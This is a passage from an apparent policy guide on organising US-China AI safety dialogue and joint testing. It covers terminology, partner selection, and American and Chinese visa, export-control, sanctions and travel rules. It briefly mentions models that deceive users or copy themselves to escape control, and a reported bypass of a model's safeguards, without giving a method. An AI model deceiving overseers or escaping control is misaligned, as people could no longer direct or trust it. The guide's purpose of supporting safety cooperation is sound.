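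Foreigners often overrate a counterpart because of a title. They take a laboratory with excellent engineers for a regulator, or an association that represents China abroad for a ministry. It is also a mistake to dismiss anyone with ties to the state. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. But ties to the state can bring access to officials, as they did for the Soviet scientists at Pugwash.

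Chinese participants have a similar problem with Americans. Several complained to Graylin that AI diplomacy has no figure like Henry Kissinger, with standing on both sides. A visitor from a Washington think tank may have less influence than they hope, so it is only fair for the visitor to explain at the start whom he or she can and cannot speak for.

### One word for safety and security

Even when the right people meet, they may misunderstand each other's terms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In discussions of AI, it has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to models that escape control. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators use it to mean security and control of information, including making sure chatbots avoid politically sensitive subjects.

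An American who proposes "joint AI safety testing" may mean testing whether a model will help make a pathogen, but if the interpreter uses *anquan*, a Chinese regulator may think of testing for banned political content. They could both agree to the proposal without noticing the difference. The American might then find that the project's results support censorship, a worry behind China Media Project's argument that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Writing "safety and security" does not solve this, since the English title of the Chinese companies' commitments already includes both words. It is better for the project's description to name the specific harm than to use the general word.

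"Secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*), a common phrase in Chinese technology policy, is more ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains that "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Controllable AI" in a Chinese document may therefore mean AI from a Chinese supplier, whether or not the system obeys its operator.

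In his speech at that conference, Xi used a different word, *shikong*, or "loss of control". Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when he applied it specifically to AI, but she thinks it is unclear whether Chinese leaders share foreign researchers' concern about systems that pursue the wrong goals. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal pointed to a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

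Official English versions can also differ from the Chinese. CnAISDA's Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and calls the body an association rather than a research network. These changes may only be meant to make the English sound natural, but they give a different impression of the body's form and priorities. Anyone planning to quote an official text, or build a proposal on its wording, should have a Chinese speaker check the original.

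### Glossaries and translations

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams noticed early that they lacked shared definitions. Each team published its own glossary so that readers could compare the two, rather than trying to agree on common definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) states that its definitions have no official standing, though the American experts took many of them from government documents. The Chinese glossary began with Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

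The work went slowly, and the first American glossary did not appear until August 2024, almost five years after the talks began. In Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and then each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans added one more in January 2026. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for meetings in the series in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

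Written definitions can reveal disagreements like the one over "strategic stability", sometimes within one country. The American experts define a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or habitable land immediately unusable. In the United States, 20 per cent is about 68 million people. An engineered disease that killed a million Americans would fall short of that, but most people who work on AI safety would surely call it a catastrophe. The experts' definition of "loss of control" is closer to how the field usually uses the term. It means that people can no longer direct or oversee a system, perhaps because it deceives them or copies itself.

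Most of the American entries concern weapons, command and escalation. There is no entry for "AI safety", "security" or "evaluation". Technical partners will have to write their own short list of terms, and it would help to include examples for each, such as one answer from a model that counts as dangerous and one that does not.

Several projects translate some of the relevant Chinese documents. DigiChina, at Stanford, publishes translations of Chinese technology policy with commentary by specialists. CSET also publishes translations, and the researcher Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing about AI in his newsletter, *ChinAI*. Readers should check which version a translator used. CSET's English text of an important Chinese standard on generative AI, for example, comes from an early draft that differs from the final one. Machine translation is good enough to show what a document is about,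 but it does not show when a phrase has a special meaning in Party writing.

### An example: a testing group looks for a partner

Imagine a small American non-profit that tests whether AI models help people to carry out cyberattacks. It wants a Chinese group to run the same published test on the same open models, so that the two can compare results. It needs engineers and permission to publish, and at this stage it does not need a government's approval of the test. A sensible order would be:

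1. Read before writing to anyone. The technical report on 18 models and Concordia AI's monitoring platform show who does this kind of work and how. The group should also have a lawyer check possible partners against the Entity List.
2. Ask Concordia AI for advice, and then ask somebody else. The Carnegie Endowment or the Oxford China Policy Lab, which helped to host the 2025 workshop, could give a second opinion on the same names.
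3. Approach a university team, such as Yao's at Tsinghua, which already works on automated testing. It has less of a conflict of interest than a laboratory that sells or promotes its own models. If the team lacks the staff or computing power, the Shanghai AI Laboratory is the natural next choice.
4. Agree on terms in both languages and run a small trial. Open models are convenient here because no company has to cooperate.
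5. Take the results to CnAISDA, CAICT or the TC260 working group, which can do something with a method that has already worked in both countries. If the university team says that it needs the association's support earlier, the Americans should follow its advice.
6. Invite companies to comment on the results before asking any of them for access to an unreleased model.

If the Americans started with the association, they would have an agreement with a group of organisations but would still need to find an engineer to talk to. Starting there would look more respectful, though, and might produce a signing ceremony within months.

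Some signs of a poorly chosen partner appear early. The partner sends staff from its international office to every call and cannot say who will run the test. It wants a memorandum and a press release before it has read the method, or it asks for unpublished test questions that the project does not need. If the "safety" category in its draft consists mostly of politically sensitive questions, the two sides have not agreed on what to study.

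A partner's freedom to publish will be clearest later, when a Chinese model does badly. A partner that will publish only the American failures is not free enough for this project, however good its engineers are. The Americans should ask about this before the trial, and they need not accept that such results cannot be published in China. The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a fairly low priority also tested coding models and published its finding that most had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

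## American rules and political risks that limit contact

American law seldom prohibits conversations with Chinese researchers, but it does regulate the visas, payments, file transfers and explanations of unpublished technical knowledge that can accompany them. Most policy meetings therefore need no licence. Joint work on AI models raises harder legal questions, and the answers to some of them changed twice within a month in 2026.

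### Visas

President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese nationals from entering the United States on an F (student) or J (exchange) visa for graduate study or research if they have certain ties to an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy" (White House, 2020). These ties are present funding from such an organisation, or past or present work, study or research there. The proclamation defines the strategy as Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use, and it exempts permanent residents and the spouses of American citizens (Federal Register, 2020).

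The immigration lawyers at Law and Border read the proclamation as covering every field that would contribute to the strategy, and the State Department has named AI among the strategy's targets. The government did not publish a list of the organisations that count, so an applicant may not know that a former employer is a problem. President Biden left the proclamation in place, and it has no expiry date.

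The proclamation affects long stays much more than short ones. A Chinese scientist normally needs a J visa to spend a year in an American laboratory, but normally attends a three-day meeting on a business visitor's visa, which the proclamation does not mention. A consular officer can still refuse that visa application or hold it for a security check.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would begin revoking the visas of some Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". Fortune (2025) put the number of Chinese students in the country at more than 270,000 in 2023–2024. Two days later, an office for international students warned in University of Colorado Boulder's *May 30, 2025* (2025) that nobody had defined "critical fields". That August President Trump spoke of admitting 600,000 Chinese students, which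 is hard to reconcile with mass revocation, but his remark did not define the fields either.

Another change affects visitors from every country. The Standard's *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students, journalists* (2026) reports a final rule that limits student and exchange visitors to a fixed stay of no more than four years, after which they must apply for an extension. The rule applies to most people who enter on those visas from 15 September 2026, according to Truthout's *Trump Administration Is Reviving a Visa Rule That Could Disrupt Higher Education*. Many doctorates take longer than four years, so a Chinese student in an American safety group may need an extension mid-project.

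The organiser of a single meeting can apply for visas early or hold the meeting in a third country. For a long research visit, an immigration lawyer needs to review the visitor's full employment history. Either way, the visitor may also need an employer's permission to leave China.

### Export controls and published research

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use them. An email to Shanghai can therefore be an export, and under the rule on deemed exports, so can a conversation in California. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of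 citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese-born researcher who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian, and someone with an American green card does not count as a foreign person.

Two exclusions free most academic work from these rules. Section 734.7 of the regulations covers published information, including anything on an open website and talks at a conference that the interested public can attend. It also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that its author intends to publish and sends to co-authors or to other researchers doing fundamental research. Section 734.8 covers knowledge that arises from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. It does not cover controlled information brought into the project from outside.

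Neither exclusion depends on whether the work concerns safety. A closed Track 2 meeting does not count as publication, and a team that decides to keep its results secret loses the exclusion for those results. This is awkward for AI safety researchers, who sometimes withhold results because the results are dangerous.

Information outside the exclusions does not automatically need a licence. Most items that are not on BIS's list of controlled items can be sent to an ordinary Chinese university without one. However, exporters do need a licence to send them to an organisation on the Entity List or for certain purposes, such as military intelligence.

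In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) to the list of controlled items. The Trump administration announced that May that it was dropping the rule, but did not formally rescind it until another rule took effect on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Weights that a company keeps private are still subject to the regulations, so the Entity List applies to them.

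The November rule mainly concerns computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip controls by renting computers in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million standard units of processing performance. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than a joint test of a finished model would use. But the limit covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so an operator may find it simplest to accept none.

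### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were now under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) added that they covered the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of export controls against a specific frontier model on national security grounds.

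An official told Axios that the government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China, but restricted foreign nationals from every country, so a British safety tester would have needed a licence too.

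The order no longer applies. On 26 June Commerce allowed some approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and Tech Policy Press quotes wording that extended this to their foreign employees. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, stating that exports and deemed exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the company also promised to work with the government on future model releases, and that Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement.

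The government withdrew the order without settling whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. That is doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review. The user never sees the weights or source code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could respond that a user can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them (distillation). A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but because the order was withdrawn, a judge may never decide the question.

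### The Entity List

People need a licence to supply an organisation on the Entity List with items that the export regulations cover. They may still read its papers, meet its staff and discuss published research with them.

Several Chinese AI bodies that an organiser might want to invite are on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Commerce added Huawei in May 2019, and SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek that October. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, which now calls itself Z.ai. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that March. Foreigners could easily confuse the academy with Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a separate body. The list also includes universities with strong military ties, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Commerce can add or remove names at any time, so an organiser should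 search the official list by both English and Chinese names shortly before sending anything.

Ownership complicates the search because in September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to companies that listed organisations own by half or more. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) warns that this is not a repeal and that BIS could reinstate the rule without further notice. An American group that plans a year of work with a Chinese start-up should therefore find out now who owns it.

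### Sanctions and the NeurIPS dispute

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps separate lists, the strictest of which covers Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Americans may not provide money, goods or services to SDNs, or to organisations at least half owned by them, without permission. The main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which include finished publications, but it is less clear how far this protects work such as editing a paper before publication.

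NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran into this problem in March 2026. Its foundation is in California and has to follow American sanctions. NeurIPS stated in that year's conference handbook that it could not accept or publish submissions from SDNs, or from anyone it reasonably believed "represents or is affiliated with an SDN". The wording comes from *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, but other news outlets describe the rule in much the same way. *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文 中國多家學會抗議*, in the Taiwanese outlet udn, relays a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin that NeurIPS had never before applied such a test at the submission stage and had usually dealt with individual cases after accepting a paper.

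The handbook appeared on 23 March. Two days later the China Computer Federation told Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott on 26 March, and the China Society of Image and Graphics also protested. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, stopped accepting applications for travel funding. It also said it would no longer count papers at the 2026 conference as representative work when assessing researchers.

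NeurIPS apologised the same day. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, corrected a link and clarified the policy. It said it welcomed submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals", but did not promise to ignore sanctions. The reports from that week do not show whether the Chinese organisations then called off their boycotts.

There was confusion about whom the rule excluded. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) reported that it excluded Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and Caixin said both were on the SDN list. But in 2021 the Treasury had put them on a different list, which stops Americans from investing in their shares but does not stop anyone from reviewing their papers. The corrected link suggests that NeurIPS had pointed authors to wider restrictions than it needed to enforce.

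Global Times counted 873 Chinese entities on the SDN list, so a rule based on the correct list would still have excluded some people. But NeurIPS could have named that list, said what the law required and continued to handle cases individually. Instead, several of China's main scientific societies protested over companies that the law may never have required NeurIPS to turn away.

### Grant conditions and company bans

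The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has attached to spending laws since 2011, bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies without a special certification. It does not apply to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic computer science.

Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, researchers on grants from any federal research agency must certify that they are not part of a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Such a program typically offers money, a title or research funds in return for acts such as transferring research without authorisation or holding an undisclosed post. The act protects scholarly talks and conferences that involve an open, reciprocal exchange of science, unless an organisation on certain government lists funds or organises them. Researchers must also disclose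 foreign appointments and support, so an honorary post at a Chinese institute can cause more trouble than a week of meetings there. A think tank funded by private donations may not be subject to these conditions, but the professors it invites often are.

Companies have gone further than the law requires. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would refuse service to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by organisations based in countries where it does not offer its models, including China. Because the ban depends on ownership, a Chinese company cannot avoid it by using a subsidiary in Singapore. One motive is to prevent distillation, in which a laboratory extracts a model's abilities by questioning it systematically. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has often warned that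 DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this to its models.

The bans may prevent a Chinese team from repeating an American safety test on the leading closed models, even when the export rules would allow it. An American partner who lent the team an account would probably break the developer's terms. The team could use open models instead, but the results may not apply to more capable closed ones.

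### Political risk and over-compliance

A participant who breaks no rule can still face accusations. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for an American, without authority, to correspond with a foreign government in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Prosecutors have brought only two cases, both in the nineteenth century, and won neither, but critics can still cite the act in the press. The Foreign Agents Registration Act is a more practical concern, because a person who lobbies or seeks publicity in the United States at a foreign body's request may have to register. Someone who lobbies for an idea they heard in Beijing should be able to show that nobody there asked them to.

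Congress has put pressure on universities with Chinese partners. In January 2025 the University of Michigan ended its long-standing joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University after the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged it to. In June 2025 President Trump tried to stop new foreign students from entering the country to attend Harvard. His proclamation (Federal Register, 2025) cites the committee's claim that Harvard researchers had worked with people in China on research that could help modernise China's military. A federal judge suspended the measure that month. The administration was fighting Harvard over several other matters, so this is weak evidence that Chinese partnerships alone would bring such a penalty.

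Neither case involved a dialogue on AI safety, and a short meeting gives investigators much less to examine than a joint institute with its own students and laboratories. But a professor deciding whether to accept an invitation may not make that distinction. A Reuters report on NeurIPS, carried by The Standard, described a growing number of investigations of Chinese scientists at American universities over alleged ties to organisations in China. Chinese-American scientists often make good participants because they know both languages and both research communities, but they probably run the greatest risk.

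Working with a Chinese institution can hurt a researcher's job prospects later. Udn reports that a doctoral student in the United States had interned at a Chinese institution that Washington later put on a sanctions list. When he looked for work, he met what he called "soft" restrictions. This is one anonymous account, but a student who heard it would have reason to avoid a Chinese partner that might be sanctioned later.

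Caution among funders is harder to document because foundations rarely publish their reasons for turning down proposals. But a foundation has reason to be cautious, since it gets little credit for a useful private meeting and could face a congressional letter after an embarrassing one. Its lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a client is more likely to blame them for a violation than for a meeting that never took place.

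The clearest evidence of over-compliance comes from organisations that acted in public. After receiving an order about foreign nationals, Anthropic removed access for everyone, perhaps because it could not reliably distinguish foreign nationals from Americans in one evening. NeurIPS had months to prepare and still published a rule that it had to correct. Avoiding China altogether may look safest to a small non-profit without an export lawyer.

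An organiser can reduce this caution by asking a lawyer which rule would stop them from giving a specific file to a specific person. Others can check the answer, and a lawyer who is asked only whether it is safe to work with Tsinghua is likely to refuse. A short written record of the agenda, the funding and the material each side handed over will also help if a journalist or congressional investigator asks about the meeting years later.

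### Three cases

Suppose an American researcher flies to Beijing to lecture publicly on a published method for testing whether models deceive their users. The published material needs no export licence, even if half the audience works for Z.ai. But somebody may then ask how the method works on a model that the speaker's company has not released, and an answer with unpublished technical details could be an export. Files on the speaker's laptop could also be an export, so it should hold only the slides. The organiser should also check whether the host is a Specially Designated National (SDN), because a lecture for an SDN might count as a forbidden service. A speaker with a federal grant should ask the university whether to report the fee and the travel costs.

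Sharing unpublished evaluation code requires more care. For example, a non-profit might want to send a university team in China new tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. If both teams are doing fundamental research and intend to publish the code, the exclusion in section 734.7 probably covers the transfer, and an email recording this intention is worth keeping. The exclusion does not apply if the non-profit means to keep the code secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. Even then, ordinary scoring software would be unlikely to need a licence if the university is not on the Entity List. Working attack code might need one, because BIS has controlled some tools for creating and delivering "intrusion software" since 2022. Publishing everything would solve the legal problem but would also give criminals access to the attacks. It would be better to publish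 the program that runs and scores the tests, and let each team write its own attacks.

The hardest case is a Chinese visitor who visits an American company's office and asks to see an unreleased model. Harvard Law Review cites BIS guidance that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, so a short demonstration on a screen, with an employee typing, is probably lawful. Letting the visitor type questions is also lawful if the Review's reading is correct, but the government took the opposite position for 18 days in June 2026. The model's answers can cause a separate problem if they contain controlled information, for example about making a weapon. Explaining how the company trained the model clearly passes on technology, and handing over a copy of the weights goes further. Whether either needs a licence depends on the visitor's employer, whether the information is on the control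 list, and any letter BIS has sent the company.

The company's lawyers will probably refuse before anyone considers these distinctions. But the visitor may not need the company's model. If the purpose is to show how the company tests for dangerous behaviour, it could use its published safety report and a live test on an open model, which the visitor could repeat at home.

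## Chinese rules and political risks that limit contact

Chinese rules can stop a meeting that American law allows. An engineer from Hangzhou with a valid American visa may still need his government's permission to travel, and China may count the unpublished work he shares with his hosts as an export. Some of these restrictions are published law. Outsiders know about others only through press reports that quote anonymous sources, and the people affected may not feel free to explain why they turned down an invitation.

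### Permission to travel

Beijing has controlled foreign travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies for years, but its restrictions on AI staff at private companies are newer. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* traces them to March 2025, when the authorities reportedly advised AI executives against visiting the United States because of worries about data leaks, technology theft and foreign recruiters. Some private-sector engineers also had to report planned trips abroad, though they did not always need approval.

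Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (26 May 2026) reported that some people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad. According to the full article in The Straits Times, government agencies had informed a mix of founders, researchers and executives. The agencies were choosing people for their importance to the country, not only for their seniority or employer, so an organiser cannot tell from a job title who needs approval. The reported rule covers all foreign travel, so moving a meeting from San Francisco to Singapore would not avoid it.

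In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need permission to leave China, even for short trips, and that the government plans to add more names to the list (relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026).

All of this rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the May report. The industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. But the account is detailed and fits the earlier advice, so an organiser should plan as if it were true.

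A senior professor who often speaks abroad presumably knows how to get approval and how long it takes, while an engineer at a start-up may be the first person in the company to ask for it. Engineers will also remember Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be sold to Meta for $2 billion. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese authorities barred two Manus founders from leaving the country while investigating the deal. A safety workshop is very different from a sale, but a cautious employee might still prefer not to draw attention by attending one.

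### Exit bans under Decree No. 841

State Council Decree No. 841 has been in force since 15 September 2026, and Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives its text in Chinese and English. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article limits exit bans on other grounds to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for bans on this ground.

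The decree does not require AI staff to ask permission before they travel. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, write that it creates no completely new system of exit approval. Han Kun (2026) also advises that the authorities may not stop someone solely because of their occupation or employer. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's reports that officials single people out because of their work. The officials may be relying on an older law, which already allows exit bans on national security grounds, or on unpublished instructions.

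Article 6 requires the authorities to give a banned person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because of this exception, a researcher could first learn of a ban at passport control.

Under two other articles, anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy and must help officials verify it, and a foreigner who makes false statements in a visa application may be barred from entry for one to five years. An organiser should not describe a workshop on AI and nuclear weapons as a "cultural exchange" to make approval easier, because the Chinese host or guest could suffer for it.

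### Export controls on Chinese AI

Chinese officials began closed talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry led the talks and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. Reuters revealed the talks on 7 July. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials were by then considering licences for both closed and open models, and might treat leaks of a company's model technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

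On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which contains a proposal and a binding rule. The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. It was open for public comment until 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes it as a draft. The binding rule, which took effect on 16 October, requires exporters to register transfers of any listed technology in advance. It also covers transfers that were already under way.

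The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts 6 AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. Licences would cover the "core technology" of a large model, which includes its weights, source code, architecture and training methods, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) puts the largest Chinese models at about a fifth of that.
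- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, or individual weights. ChinaTalk found four Chinese models above this line, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations. The measures include overall performance, usage, training efficiency and safety, so a model could come under control because it did well in a safety ranking.

Whatever a model's size, the draft would also ban its export if it was trained on China's "core data", and would require a licence for many models trained on "important data". According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A foreign partner cannot check whether a model was trained on such data and will have to rely on the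 developer.

### Joint research and shared weights

The draft does not close off Chinese open models, because its controls would not cover anything already in the public domain through an open release or an academic paper. Concordia AI reached a similar view in its 29 October analysis, calling the rules "not the end of open weight" in the title. The table shows how the draft would treat some common requests, based on the ministry's answers in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) and on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). "Restricted" means the technology would need a licence.

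| What the Chinese partner wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Run a joint test on weights that anyone can already download | No control |
| Let Americans question a restricted model over the internet | No control |
| Openly release the weights of a new restricted model | Licence, with automatic approval |
| Share restricted technology in joint research that uses overseas resources | Licence, with automatic approval |
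| Install an unreleased restricted model on an American group's servers | Licence |
| Send abroad a model trained on "core data" | Ban |

American law has not settled how to treat questions typed into a model, and the Chinese draft is clearer on this point. The draft is less clear about joint research, because the ministry does not say whether American money, computers or staff would each count as "overseas resources". Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on the automatic approvals until the final rules appear.

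For now, the registration requirement matters more. A Chinese organisation must register before it licenses listed technology, including model weights, to a foreign user, and it must decide for itself whether the technology is on the list. According to ChinaTalk, the organisation must state on the form who will receive the technology, what they will use it for and how secret it is. The form also mentions transfers without a contract. Researchers often share files with co-authors this way, so a Chinese team should ask the ministry before it sends an unreleased model abroad. A mistake could be serious, because breaking technology-export rules is one of the grounds for an exit ban under Decree No. 841. The wording of the two measures neither singles out researchers nor exempts them.

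Registration can be quick. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them abroad. The Next Web had not verified the claim, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The experience of two well-known companies in the policy's first week is also a poor guide to how long a university laboratory would wait.

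The list includes tools that safety researchers build. AI systems that find software vulnerabilities would need a licence if they meet certain benchmarks, and so would very accurate detectors of synthetic media. The draft would ban the export of some systems that write malicious code and adapt it to avoid detection. A joint test of hacking skills could involve both the systems that find vulnerabilities and those that write malicious code, which is another reason for each team to write its own attacks.

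### Foreign non-profits, data and secrets

An American non-profit that wants to hold or pay for an event in mainland China must also comply with the law on overseas non-governmental organisations, which has been in force since 2017. The police administer the law, which covers foundations and think tanks. A foreign group can open a registered office, which requires a Chinese government body as its sponsor. For a single project, a Chinese partner can instead file for a "temporary activity" at least 15 days before it starts. The partner must be a state body, a public institution such as a university, or a registered social organisation, so a private AI company cannot file.

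A group that has done neither may not run activities in China or pay somebody else to run them. A foreign funder therefore cannot use the common shortcut of sending money to a Chinese friend to book the room. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, or between scientific research institutes, come under separate rules, so an American university may find it easier than a non-profit to be the formal co-host. The law is less clear about a think tank that only sends two people to a meeting that Tsinghua organises and pays for. If in doubt, the host should ask the police.

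The host will usually need approval of its own. Chinese universities and state institutes commonly require staff to clear foreign visitors and international events with an internal office, and a large conference may need a ministry's consent. Many of these procedures are internal and differ between institutions, so the organiser has to ask the host what it needs, how long approval takes and whether changing the guest list would restart the process.

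Data rules are less of an obstacle than many foreigners expect. In March 2024 China exempted academic cooperation data from its main data-export procedures if it contains no personal information or important data. The same rules let free-trade zones draw up their own lists of data that need review. 上海市互联网信息办公室's *《中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024 版）》答记者问* explains the list Shanghai has published. A spreadsheet of test scores should rarely cause difficulty, but records of real conversations between Chinese users and a chatbot might, since they often contain personal details.

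Secrecy law is harder to plan for. The version in force since May 2024 protects state secrets and "work secrets", meaning official information that is not a state secret but could do harm if released. People whose jobs involve state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and may still need it for a time after they leave the job. An expert at a ministry's think tank may be unable to discuss a draft standard that looks harmless to a foreigner. The 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law goes further, covering documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. An American who presses for unpublished results on how well a Chinese model can hack may put the person who answers at risk.

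### Risks for foreign visitors

In November 2024 the US State Department lowered its travel advice for mainland China from Level 3 to Level 2 of four, "exercise increased caution". It still warned that the authorities enforce local laws arbitrarily, including by stopping foreigners from leaving. It said Chinese officials had questioned or detained foreigners, including academics and former government employees, and many Track 2 participants belong to one of these groups. The department revises its advice often, so the current version may differ.

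The best-known think tank case is that of Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group. China detained him in December 2018, days after Canada had arrested a Huawei executive at the request of the United States, and held him for more than a thousand days. His detention followed a dispute that had nothing to do with his work, so choosing topics carefully would not have protected him. Such cases are rare, though, and foreign experts attend AI events in China every year.

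The Jerusalem Post reports that two State Council decrees issued in April 2026 allow China to stop employees of foreign companies from leaving the country if those companies help enforce foreign sanctions against it. It is unclear whether the decrees could also apply to non-profits or scientific conferences. An American organisation that has publicly turned away a sanctioned Chinese institution should ask a lawyer about this risk before its staff travel to China.

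The risk also differs between members of a delegation. China does not recognise dual nationality, and it may block another country's consular help to someone it regards as Chinese. A visitor with relatives in China may worry about them. State security officers can inspect phones and laptops under rules in force since July 2024, so visitors should bring devices without confidential files or contact lists. Participants should be able to decline the trip without giving a reason. Organisers should not treat one colleague's safe visit as proof that the next person will be safe.

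### What organisers can change

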